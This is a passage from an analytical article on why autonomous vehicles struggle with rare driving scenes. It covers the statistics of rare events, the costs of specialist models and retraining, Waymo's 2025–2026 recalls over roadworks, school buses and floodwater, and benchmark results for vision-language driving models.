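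Liu and Feng argue that the main obstacle is how rarely dangerous situations occur among an enormous number of possible driving conditions, and that the shape of the tail is not essential. But both seem to matter, because the shape of the tail determines how many repairs a company needs, and rarity determines how much driving it takes to find the examples for each one.

The coverage limit therefore rests on argument, and its strength depends on how scenes are distributed and how many types of scene one repair covers, both of which are unknown. If a work-zone model also works for burst water mains and fallen trees, 10,000 types might need far fewer than 10,000 repairs.

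### Too few examples to learn from

In the 1/rank example, the thousandth most common type makes up about one in 9,800 unusual scenes. A fleet would have to drive nearly a million kilometres to record it once, and nearly a billion to record it 1,000 times. A large fleet can eventually drive that far, but rarer types take even longer to record.

Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity". They say that in perception, common cases can outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for uneven training data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one. The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

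Their mathematical argument concerns the small adjustments that training makes to a network's weights. Training estimates each adjustment from a batch of examples. If dangerous scenes are rare, most batches contain none, and the useful signal disappears among random variation from ordinary scenes. Let p be the share of dangerous scenes in the data. Liu and Feng prove that

V_all ≥ (1/p) × V_rare

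where V_all is the variance of the estimated adjustment when training uses every scene, and V_rare is the variance when it ignores the contribution of ordinary ones. For p = 1/1,000, using every scene makes the estimate at least 1,000 times as variable.

The proof assumes that the adjustments from ordinary scenes cancel out on average, and that an adjustment's size doesn't depend on whether the scene is dangerous. The second assumption is most plausible early in training. Under these assumptions, the result also supports part of the usual repair, since searching the logs for rare scenes and training on them is a way to avoid the noise from ordinary scenes. But choosing the scenes is difficult. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, crashes alone are not enough because the model also needs near misses to learn which actions prevented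 a crash.

Ghosh and colleagues searched thousands of hours of video for ROADWork and still found only tens or hundreds of examples of the rarest situations. Temporary signs were scarcer. When the team sorted the signs by picture, they had to put every kind with fewer than five examples into a single category called "other".

Pasting outlined objects into other images, as a substitute for real, hand-labelled examples, had mixed results. It raised average precision for signs from 17.6 to 25.0, but across the broader object categories it added only half a point and lowered the score for small objects from 16.0 to 13.3. In driving, small objects are usually the distant ones that a car needs to detect early.

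The researchers also tried replacing hand-drawn outlines with ones from Segment Anything, a general object-outlining network. The detector trained on the automatic outlines scored about as well on workers and police officers as the one trained on hand-drawn outlines, but 26.9 points lower on arrow boards. The automatic outlines worked worst on a rare object, where they would have saved the most searching and labelling. These experiments show that training data limits object recognition, but the evidence for a similar limit in planning is mostly indirect.

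### Deciding when a specialist should take over

A model trained for roadworks can help only if the system recognises roadworks. *WZPlanner* describes an earlier design that switched between following the map, the lane markings and a work-zone boundary. The design's performance depended on choosing the right mode, so even a perfect boundary-following mode would not have helped while the car was still following the map.

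Even a single network may need such a switch. In closed-loop tests, *WZPlanner*'s own system normally adjusts the path towards the middle of the lane, but turns this adjustment off within 25 metres of a detected work zone. If the network misses the work zone, the adjustment stays on and could pull the car back towards the closed lane.

Ghosh and colleagues searched other image collections for work zones by looking for images with at least three work-zone objects, of at least two kinds, covering at least 10% of the image. This rule suits a search, where missing a few images does little harm, but it would be a poor way for a car to decide when to switch to a work-zone model. A row of cones with no sign, barrier or work vehicle in view would fail because cones are only one kind of object. The car might also be almost at the work zone before the objects covered enough of the image, because with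 a camera like ROADWork's, a cone 75 centimetres tall and 20 metres away covers roughly 0.1% of it.

A repair can also depend on recognising the model's mistake. According to *WorkDrive*, the system in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) compares a model's bad paths with a stored list of failure patterns and corrects them by rule. This can work well for listed patterns, but a new kind of mistake would have no matching correction.

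A general novelty detector could send unfamiliar scenes to a fallback, but it would not determine which specialist to use. The design requires some way to activate specialists, but none of these tests measured how often activation fails on real roads.

### False alarms from a hundred detectors

Making a detector more sensitive helps a specialist take over in time, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose a company has 100 specialists, each with a detector that is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary scenes. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one detector is wrong on a given scene is

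1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

If the car enters a new scene every ten seconds, one of the specialists interferes unnecessarily about once every 105 seconds. For the combined error rate to stay at 1%, each detector could be wrong on only about 0.01% of ordinary scenes.

The 9.5% figure assumes that the detectors make errors independently. If all 100 were wrong on the same scenes, the combined rate would stay at 0.1%, and if no two were ever wrong on the same scene, it would be 10%. Detectors trained on similar data probably share many errors, so the real rate is probably below 9.5%. A false alarm can be harmless if it only slows the car slightly on an empty road. But Liu and Feng warn in the 2022 version of their paper that too many false alarms could make a car overcautious, while a single missed danger could be fatal.

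Even a single detector raises false alarms. When Ghosh and colleagues searched BDD100K, a large set of US driving images, with their trained detector, about 15% of the images it flagged were not work zones. On Mapillary, the figure was 23%. These percentages can't be used directly in the formula because they are shares of the flagged images, while the formula uses the share of ordinary scenes that a detector flags. The estimate of how false alarms accumulate across specialists comes from arithmetic, and no published experiment cited here runs 100 specialists in one car.

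### Conflicts between specialists and forgotten skills

On the example street, a lane-closure specialist would direct the car to the left of the cones. A specialist trained to prevent wrong-way driving would keep it to the right of the centre line. Each is correct for the scenes it was built for, so the planner needs a rule for choosing between them. With 100 specialists, there are 4,950 pairs to check for such conflicts, not counting scenes that activate three at once.

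Koopman gives the example of a child wearing a T-shirt with a large picture of a stop sign on it. A pedestrian detector and a stop-sign detector could both respond, and the car's action would depend on which takes priority. His team also found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. A rule for choosing between detectors would not have helped in that case, because the problem was in one network's training data.

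One special-purpose model can also improve another's results. Ghosh and colleagues used their work-zone detector to crop and enlarge signs before passing them to a text-reading model. On small signs, the share of words read correctly rose from 13.2% to 34.5%. Giving the detector's output to a fine-tuned vision-language model also made that model's scene descriptions more accurate. In both cases, one model supplied information to another, which is easier than combining two models that propose different paths. The argument that such conflicts would multiply remains untested at scale.

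Fine-tuning one shared model avoids most disputes between separate specialists, but it can erase skills the model already had. The same weights produce the model's behaviour in every scene. If engineers train only on new roadworks, they minimise

L_new(w)

where w stands for the weights and L_new is the error on the new scenes. Nothing in this expression penalises a change that makes ordinary junctions worse. The usual remedy is to mix in old examples and minimise

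L_new(w) + c × L_old(w)

where c sets how much the old scenes count. This protects the skills that the old examples cover. It can't protect one that nobody thought to include, and with each repair there are more old scenes to keep and retest.

This loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. *Generalizing End-To-End Autonomous Driving In Real-World Environments Using Zero-Shot LLMs* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives it as a reason not to fine-tune a language model to control a car directly, but describes it as a potential drawback and doesn't measure it. The closest measurement is in *The Constant Eye*, covered earlier, where an image encoder became more sensitive to changes in appearance after further training on driving.

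In a milder case, Lambertenghi and colleagues' model kept its usual success rate but steered less steadily. *WorkDrive* reports only work-zone results, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model got worse on ordinary roads. These studies show that retraining can have side effects, but none shows a driving model losing a whole skill.

A repair may also fail. Koopman cites Waymo's trouble with school buses, which persisted after extra training. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour hard to correct because engineers can't easily tell which new examples would change it.

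### Where special-purpose models work well

Known failures are still worth repairing despite these limits. In the 1/rank example, the ten most common types account for 30% of encounters with unusual scenes, so the first few repairs help a lot even under this less favourable law. A company should also repair some rare failures early if they could kill someone. Cones, lane closures and temporary signs are common enough in most cities to justify their own training data, however the other types are distributed.

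Narrow models are also easier to test. An engineer can compare a predicted work-zone boundary with the true one and see whether it is off by 20 centimetres or two metres. A path from a general model is harder to judge, because several paths may be acceptable and the model may have found a good one through a shortcut. This argument rests on how the models are designed, and *WZPlanner*'s results in new towns suggest that such tests are useful only if they include unfamiliar places.

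Speed is a more clearly measured advantage. On the same graphics processor, the camera version of *WZPlanner*'s network took 9.6 milliseconds per image, while SimLingo, which includes a vision-language model, took 727 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 13 centimetres in 9.6 milliseconds and 10 metres in 727. Dong and colleagues found a similar difference in 2024. Four multimodal language models took about six to eight seconds per answer on average, while the team's small driving network responded within milliseconds. Hardware and large models have improved since, but a small network will still need less computation.

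The specialist was also competitive in driving. Over 211 simulated work-zone routes, the camera version of *WZPlanner* had a driving score of 63.0 and 45 collisions, compared with 59.3 and 71 for SimLingo. But it finished only 31.3% of the routes without an infraction, while SimLingo finished 37.4%. The comparison is not quite even, because some of the routes were in the two towns where the specialist had trained. A separate lidar-based rule also controlled its speed and could stop the car, which may account for some of the avoided collisions.

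One software release can correct the same fault in every car, so repairs accumulate in a way that human experience does not. The labelled scenes can also be used to train later models. Ghosh and colleagues published the ROADWork dataset in 2024 to train detectors and path predictors, and in 2026 *WorkDrive* used it to train a kind of vision-language model that Ghosh's team had not tested.

That kind of fine-tuning seems the best form of the repair. A single network that receives the whole scene and outputs one path doesn't need a separate detector to activate each skill, and there are no conflicting outputs from specialist models to reconcile. Training on cones may also help it handle barrels and barriers. But it still needs examples, and its developers still have to check for forgotten skills. Liu and Feng recommend combining better use of rare data, models that generalise and reason better,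 and measures that make dangerous situations less frequent. For the example street, that could mean fine-tuning on recorded lane closures and slowing the car whenever cones appear ahead.

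## What recalls show about targeted fixes

Waymo made roughly this kind of repair in June 2026, after 13 of its robotaxis had driven into freeway roadworks. New software improved the cars' recognition of roadworks and slowed them when they might be in a work zone. By autumn, Waymo cars were entering closed freeway lanes again.

Much of the detail comes from recall reports. A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report the defect and a remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns all its cars and updates their software itself, so no customer has to bring a car in for repair, and the company has sometimes filed the report after finishing the update. Waymo also writes the reports, so the causes they give are the company's own explanation.

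### Thirteen cars in freeway roadworks

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Knutsson, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including improvements to how the cars detect and respond to closures.

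On 18 May seven Waymo cars on Bay Area freeways drove between the cones that closed the neighbouring lane and entered lanes under construction. A Bay Area couple said that their Waymo car had sped through a construction zone with police behind it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 cars able to drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

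According to the report, the software failed to recognise the roadworks "and/or" wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. We can't tell from this wording how many cars had each fault, and the two faults need different repairs. A car with the first fault may have treated the cones as separate objects with gaps between them. A car with the second may have recognised the closure but still planned a path through it because the planner put too much weight on avoiding another hazard.

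Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The new software improved recognition, slowed the car and gave roadworks more priority over other hazards. It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote workers do more for a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

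Neither this version of the report nor the shorter one that NHTSA received on 17 June states how Waymo made the changes. The company may have trained a separate model for roadworks, retrained a network already in the car or adjusted a setting in the planner.

### Closed lanes again in the autumn

The next freeway recall, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The recall lists three more incidents on 9 November, when three cars drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which takes the incident dates from the recall documents, reports that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

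Press accounts of those last three entries differ slightly. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places all three in one closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a summary of press reports, says they happened "on separate occasions", which could still mean different times on 9 November. It also mentions a report that the recall covers 3,871 cars, but that is the figure for the June recall, and the November recall covers 4,488.

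According to Rivers, a day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car tried to overtake police patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them in a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. June's software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only where the car detected possible roadworks. If there were no roadworks near the roadblock, that improvement would not have applied, even though the car needed to respond in much the same way.

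Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving or testing on the state's freeways. A department spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The spokesperson said the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

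According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country on 18 November and filed the recall the next day. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

Waymo therefore made at least three attempts to fix the problem before it temporarily stopped driving on freeways: the operational changes after Phoenix, the June software and the update of 6 November. More entries followed each attempt. It is harder to tell whether they became rarer. The counts are similar, with 13 incidents within 38 days in the spring and 11 within 40 days in the autumn, but Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and its fleet may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn. The autumn recall also includes cars with Waymo's sixth-generation system, which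 the June recall did not cover, and press accounts don't give separate incident counts for the two generations.

### School buses, floodwater and police officers

Waymo's other recalls in the same twelve months show different ways for a fix to fall short, or to avoid the driving problem altogether.

| Recall | Filed | Cars | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on after stopping for a school bus | Software, installed by 17 November 2025 |
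| 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| 26E035 | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway roadworks | Software and operational changes, with software installed by 29 June |
| 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | None ready, freeway driving suspended |
| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer | Software, installed by 6 November |

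The school-bus fault appeared after an update to another part of the software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

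The fault came from how the new prediction method interacted with an older rule in an uncommon scene, so engineers testing the method on its own might have found nothing wrong. To find the fault, they would have had to retest school-bus stops after a change that had no obvious connection with them. Because the whole fleet runs the same software, Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars had the defect.

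Waymo noticed a rise in such incidents in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for the bus. By then police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, though no car had hit anyone.

The school district in Austin, Texas, said that Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally after software updates, with five violations in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November violations may have involved cars still waiting for the final fix, but the December one came two weeks after the last installation. The district had documented 19 violations when Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving during school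 pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. On 5 December Waymo announced the recall, said that it considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The same violation can have another cause, such as a remote worker's wrong answer about a school bus in January 2026. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

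In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. It adds that the total is hidden and that the query is not a finding against Waymo. The company says it has had no school-bus citations since March. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

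Most incidents came after the fix, but that period was much longer, so the fix may still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 36 weeks of school followed before the query. If incidents continued throughout, the weekly number could have fallen by almost three quarters and most incidents would still have come after the fix.

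Waymo's statement about citations makes this explanation less convincing. If the incidents themselves stopped at the start of March, those after the fix occurred over about 12 school weeks. For that period to contain more incidents than the nine weeks before the fix, the weekly average must have stayed above three quarters of its earlier level. In that case, the November update achieved little by itself, and something later, perhaps another update or better instructions for remote workers, did more. A larger fleet or closer attention from schools could also have raised the count.

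The fix may still have worked on the fault it addressed. Waymo's report defines the defect as a car wrongly calculating that it is in the way, while NHTSA counted every car that passed a stopped school bus, whatever the reason. A repair can completely eliminate that miscalculation and still leave other causes of cars passing stopped buses, such as the remote worker's mistake.

Waymo used a different kind of remedy for floodwater. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This was an interim measure, and NHTSA required the company to describe the final remedy in an amended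 report.

This kind of restriction shrinks the operational design domain without changing the planner. It is a sensible first response because it can take effect within hours and needs no training examples. But it prevents only encounters that the company can anticipate. The company can check the forecast for heavy rain and may find planned roadworks in a schedule, but a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day. The freeway suspension misses fewer encounters, but it stops the whole freeway service.

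The manual-traffic-control recall followed a collision at a junction. The car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面) describes the defect as a failure to stay still after first stopping for an officer's signal.

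Better gesture recognition might not prevent this, because the car cannot see the officer's gestures once a lorry is in the way. The software has to treat the last signal as valid until another one replaces it. Jiemian dates the corrected software to 17 September, while Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November. Both can be right if Waymo released the software on the first date and the last car received it on the second. The release that caused the school-bus fault also took several weeks to reach the whole fleet.

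In both the school-bus and officer cases, a car stopped correctly and then moved too soon. The fix for officers came ten months after every car had received the school-bus fix. The school-bus fix changed how the software ranked two priorities, which would not help it retain a signal from an officer it could no longer detect. A person who learned to wait for the bus, by contrast, might apply the same lesson to the officer.

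### What can be inferred about targeted fixes

The freeway case is the clearest evidence that a targeted update can miss later examples of the problem it was meant to solve. "Freeway roadworks" included closed ramps, cones beside an open lane and at least some closures that the June software did not handle. The earlier long-tail calculation assumed that each repair handled its type of scene perfectly. If other types are as varied as freeway roadworks, more repairs will be needed than there are types of scene.

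These recalls are evidence about what happens when engineers fix known failures one at a time, whatever kind of software they change. They are not a test of special-purpose models, because a general model retrained on roadworks or a badly chosen weight in a hand-written planner could have led to the same sequence of events.

The recalls also don't establish a failure rate. The two recalls included 24 freeway entries, or about one for every eight million of the more than 200 million autonomous miles Waymo has reported, but most of those miles had nothing to do with freeway closures. A useful rate would divide the entries by the number of closures the cars reached. If they reached 500, they failed at about one in 20, and if they reached 50,000, at about one in 2,000. Neither the June report nor the press accounts of the November one include this number.

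All five recalls concern Waymo, and they are a poor basis for ranking it against Tesla, Zoox or the Chinese operators. The number of recalls depends on how far a company's cars travel without a human driver, which roads they use and how readily the company reports defects.

### How the crash rate can be low at the same time

Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers cites alongside the November recalls. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians when it announced the school-bus recall. Both figures are the company's own, and the second is a reduction of about 92%.

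A percentage like this compares two rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile) / (human crashes per mile)

The human crash rate is the harder one to get right. It should come from the same cities and similar roads, since freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and it should count crashes of the same severity. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while a federal order requires Waymo to report crashes to NHTSA. Counting only reported human crashes would therefore understate both the human crash rate and Waymo's advantage. Serious crashes usually do get reported, so underreporting should affect the 95% figure less. Even so, the choice of roads and the definition of "serious" can change the result considerably.

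Suppose the figure is right. It can still be true that the cars are worse than people at passing a closed lane, because rare scenes hardly affect a crash rate, just as they hardly affect a benchmark average:

average rate = Σ (share of miles in scene type i) × (crash rate in scene type i)

In a hypothetical example, human drivers crash once per million miles in ordinary traffic and ten times per million miles beside lane closures, while a robotaxi crashes 0.05 times and 100 times, respectively. If one mile in 10,000 is beside a closure, the overall averages are 1.0009 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.06 for the robotaxi. The robotaxi therefore crashes 94% less often overall, even though it crashes ten times as often as human drivers beside closures.

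The actual incidents affected Waymo's crash rate even less than that, because neither the 11 autumn entries nor the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall caused any collisions. But, as with Wayve's 90-city tour, such a short record without collisions proves little. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of 11 in a row without one would be about 5%. This calculation treats the entries as independent, which makes the record look stronger than it is, because three of them happened on the same day near the same place.

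Waymo's errors also differ from human drivers' in how they cluster, which the average doesn't show. Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, all seven in the Bay Area on another, and three more on 9 November, so three days account for 15 of the 24. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next usually has a fresh chance of reading it correctly. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, others are likely to do the same until the company intervenes. A road crew could therefore see several cars come through the same gap in the cones in one night, even if the fleet's yearly crash rate is far below that of human drivers.

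## General-purpose models and synthetic training scenes

Engineers might need to make fewer fixes if they started from a model that had already learned what a closed road is. A model may learn this from pretraining on the web, because captions, driving manuals and news reports explain what wet-paint signs, flaggers and barriers mean. But this pretraining doesn't teach it exactly where to drive past the cones, which a car needs to know to within a few tens of centimetres.

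Developers can also generate synthetic scenes to train a model on more rare events than a fleet records. Researchers often combine the two approaches by training a pretrained model on these scenes.

### A language model as a guide

Two small experiments by Dong and colleagues in 2024 show why general knowledge is attractive. In the first, which involved no language model, a small end-to-end network learned to pass an obstacle in the middle of three lanes by moving left or right. It always succeeded in that scene, but its success rate fell to 44% when a second obstacle blocked the left lane and to 78% when one blocked the right lane. If the network had ignored the second obstacle, the two rates would total about 100%, because each choice of side succeeds in one scene and fails in the other. They total 122%, so the second obstacle apparently had only a modest effect on its choice of side.

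In the other experiment, a radio-controlled car drove down a hallway with a phone as its camera and computer. Its small driving network had trained on 60 short drives with one cone or none. The test hallway had cones and bins in a zigzag, and the network got through in 40% of runs. Dong and colleagues then added a language model with no driving training, which described the obstacles and the free space and chose "left", "middle" or "right". The success rate rose to between 63% and 83%, depending on the language model. Each answer took several seconds, and the small network kept following the previous answer until the new one arrived.

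Those language models are now outdated and the car was a toy, but the result still illustrates what general knowledge can add. The small network had already learned to steer left, right and straight ahead, so the language model only had to choose among them. On the example street, a language model could help a planner that had learned how to cross the centre line but not when, though it would do little for one that had never learned the manoeuvre.

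### From images to a path

A vision-language-action model combines general knowledge and driving in one system. A small network called a projector converts the image encoder's features into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, built a compact model that represents a scene with 552 tokens, 432 from camera features and 120 from a grid of the road viewed from above.

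The language model combines these tokens with the route command and the car's speed. It can pass the resulting hidden states, which are lists of numbers, straight to the part that calculates the path. Or it can first write out its reasoning, one token at a time. The probability of a text y₁, …, yₙ for a scene x is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor requires another step of computation, so longer explanations take more time to generate. Each token also depends on the ones before it. If the model writes early on that there is a cyclist ahead when there isn't, that false statement becomes part of the input for the rest of the explanation.

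A driving model can also write the path itself as text. Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs*, trained a model to write one pair of coordinates for each second of the path, and software then fits a smooth curve through the points. Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models can reason in text but generate the path with a separate diffusion network, which starts from random noise and refines it into a path.

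A model can lose useful knowledge at several points in this process. For example, it may recognise an object but not know its position in metres. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about rare scenes recorded by cars from the self-driving company Motional. Without extra training, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69.2% of the geometry questions that were multiple-choice but only 3.9% of those that required a number. When it had to predict future movement, its predicted positions were off by an average of 38 metres.

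Fine-tuning a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 92.0% on the multiple-choice geometry questions and from 2.8% to 37.1% on the numerical ones. Practice with the dataset's coordinates and answer formats may explain some of that improvement. These scores don't cover the stronger general models that have appeared since Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The conversion from pixels to metres also depends on where the cameras are mounted. Azevedo and colleagues trained a model on WOD-E2E, Waymo's public collection of rare driving situations, and tested it on Nvidia recordings from cars with different cameras. Training the model to also mark nearby vehicles on a grid reduced the average path error by 10.1%. The benefit shrank as they added training data from other camera arrangements, apparently because the more varied data taught the model some of the same geometry.

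Fine-tuning can also erase knowledge. Azevedo and colleagues' model correctly answered 29.2% of a set of questions about street scenes before any driving training, 11.1% after training on WOD-E2E, and 7.0% after training on both WOD-E2E and NAVSIM. Its scores fell even though the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, a method meant to limit forgetting. The model may have lost some of its ability to answer questions at all, rather than its knowledge of roads, but these scores still measure forgetting more directly than the changes in image features described earlier.

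When questions made up about a tenth of the training data, the model answered 60.2% correctly, partly because it had practised the question format. Its driving also improved slightly, with the error at the end of its planned paths on WOD-E2E falling from 6.02 to 5.85 metres. Keeping some language in the training data therefore seems worthwhile, at least for a small model like this one, with about two billion parameters.

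### Driving with the language switched off

*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written reasoning affects driving by running the SimLingo model with and without it on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. The study repeated the runs and used statistical tests to separate real effects from chance. Writing out its reasoning helped SimLingo on 14.5% of routes, harmed it on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

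They then trained a small network, called a gate, to decide at each moment whether SimLingo should write out its reasoning. The gate receives SimLingo's hidden state and has about 110,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the main model's. They trained it on examples from about 400 other routes, labelled by whether written reasoning had raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points. With the gate, SimLingo wrote its reasoning on 21% of frames and successfully completed 76.2% of routes, compared with 66.9% when it almost always wrote and 69.6% when it never did.

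Whether language helps seems to depend on the weaknesses of the driving model as well as on the road. When Ling and colleagues used a measure of route complexity to decide when the model should use language, the success rate was at most 71.4%, about the same as when they switched language on at random half the time. When a gate trained on a different driving model made that decision for SimLingo, the success rate was only 71.6%.

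The gate did not narrow the generalisation gap on Fail2Drive, the simulator benchmark that pairs familiar routes with changed ones. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, that Ling and colleagues reported. BLUE is SimLingo with the gate.

| Model | Language model | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Yes | 79.3 | 55.0 | 24.3 |
| BLUE | Yes | 84.0 | 59.0 | 25.0 |
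| BevAD | No | 83.3 | 68.7 | 14.6 |
| TFv6 | No | 93.3 | 70.7 | 22.6 |
| BridgeDrive | No | 95.0 | 75.0 | 20.0 |

BLUE drove better than SimLingo on both kinds of route, but its performance dropped just as much when the routes were changed. The three models without a language model all did better than these two on the changed routes, but they also had more sensors. SimLingo and BLUE each use a single camera, while BevAD uses six cameras, and TFv6 and BridgeDrive use lidar. The table therefore shows that other models can do better without language, but not that language makes generalisation worse.

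### Results on rare scenes from real roads

CARLA's simulated graphics and traffic may put web-trained models at a disadvantage, because most of their pretraining images show the real world. Several recent datasets instead test these models on recordings of rare real situations.

A driver can often choose among several good paths, so Waymo's WOD-E2E uses human ratings of three possible paths for selected moments. A model's score depends on how well its path matches the highly rated ones. The paths that human drivers took score 8.13. Azevedo and colleagues' best model scored 8.12 on the public validation scenes and 7.90 on the test scenes, where the best model in their comparison scored 8.08.

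Scores this close to the human one look impressive, but the test is open-loop, so the models never had to follow their own paths.

Nuances of the scoring matter in nuReasoning too. Its 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each come from several US cities, including Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. They have labels that explain where objects are, why the driver acted as they did, and what might have happened if the driver had acted differently. The planning score, also open-loop, is

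NC × DA × (0.3·EP + 0.2·C + 0.5·HL)

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DA for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, C for comfort and HL for similarity to the human driver's path.

Alpamayo 1.5, which was not trained on this dataset, scored 50.5 out of 100, while three models that were trained on it scored between 55.7 and 59.1. Alpamayo was about as good as those models at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Most of the gap came from similarity to the human path, where it scored 33.8 and they scored 49 to 52. Some of its paths may have been safe but different from the driver's, but an open-loop test can't show whether they were.

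In the most informative comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on the same clips with and without the explanatory labels. The labels raised its planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 and reduced its average path error from 1.94 to 1.56 metres, although the model wrote no explanations during the test. They also trained a version that wrote its reasoning before planning. It scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for a similar version that planned directly, and took about 8.5 times as long.

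In this experiment, training the model on explanations helped, but having it generate them while driving did not. The labels may have made the model represent objects and risks that it would not have needed to represent if it had learned only from recorded paths. The path network would then be able to use that information from the hidden states before the model generated any explanation.

### Better explanations and better paths

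In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a different kind of explanation to more than 416,000 frames of WOD-E2E. People picked up to five things in each frame that should affect the driving decision and ranked them by importance. The labels give each object's position in the image, what it implies for the car, and how the driver should respond. The researchers trained eight models with these labels and compared them with versions adapted to the original WOD-E2E data. Another language model, GPT-5.5, graded the models' explanations.

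The average grade for explanations of driving decisions rose by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average path rating rose by 1.60. But the path figure includes models that could barely produce a path before. One model's path was 16 metres off after one second, so much of its improvement must have come from learning to write sensible coordinates.

The two Alpamayo models are better evidence because they already planned reasonable paths before this training. Alpamayo 1.5's path rating rose from 6.66 to 7.81, and the grade for its driving explanations rose from 0.61 to 0.80. The older Alpamayo R1's path rating rose from 7.05 to 7.66, but its explanation grade only went from 0.60 to 0.61. After training, R1 ranked last of the eight models on explanations and second on paths. The training often improved both, but a model's score on one poorly predicted its score on the other.

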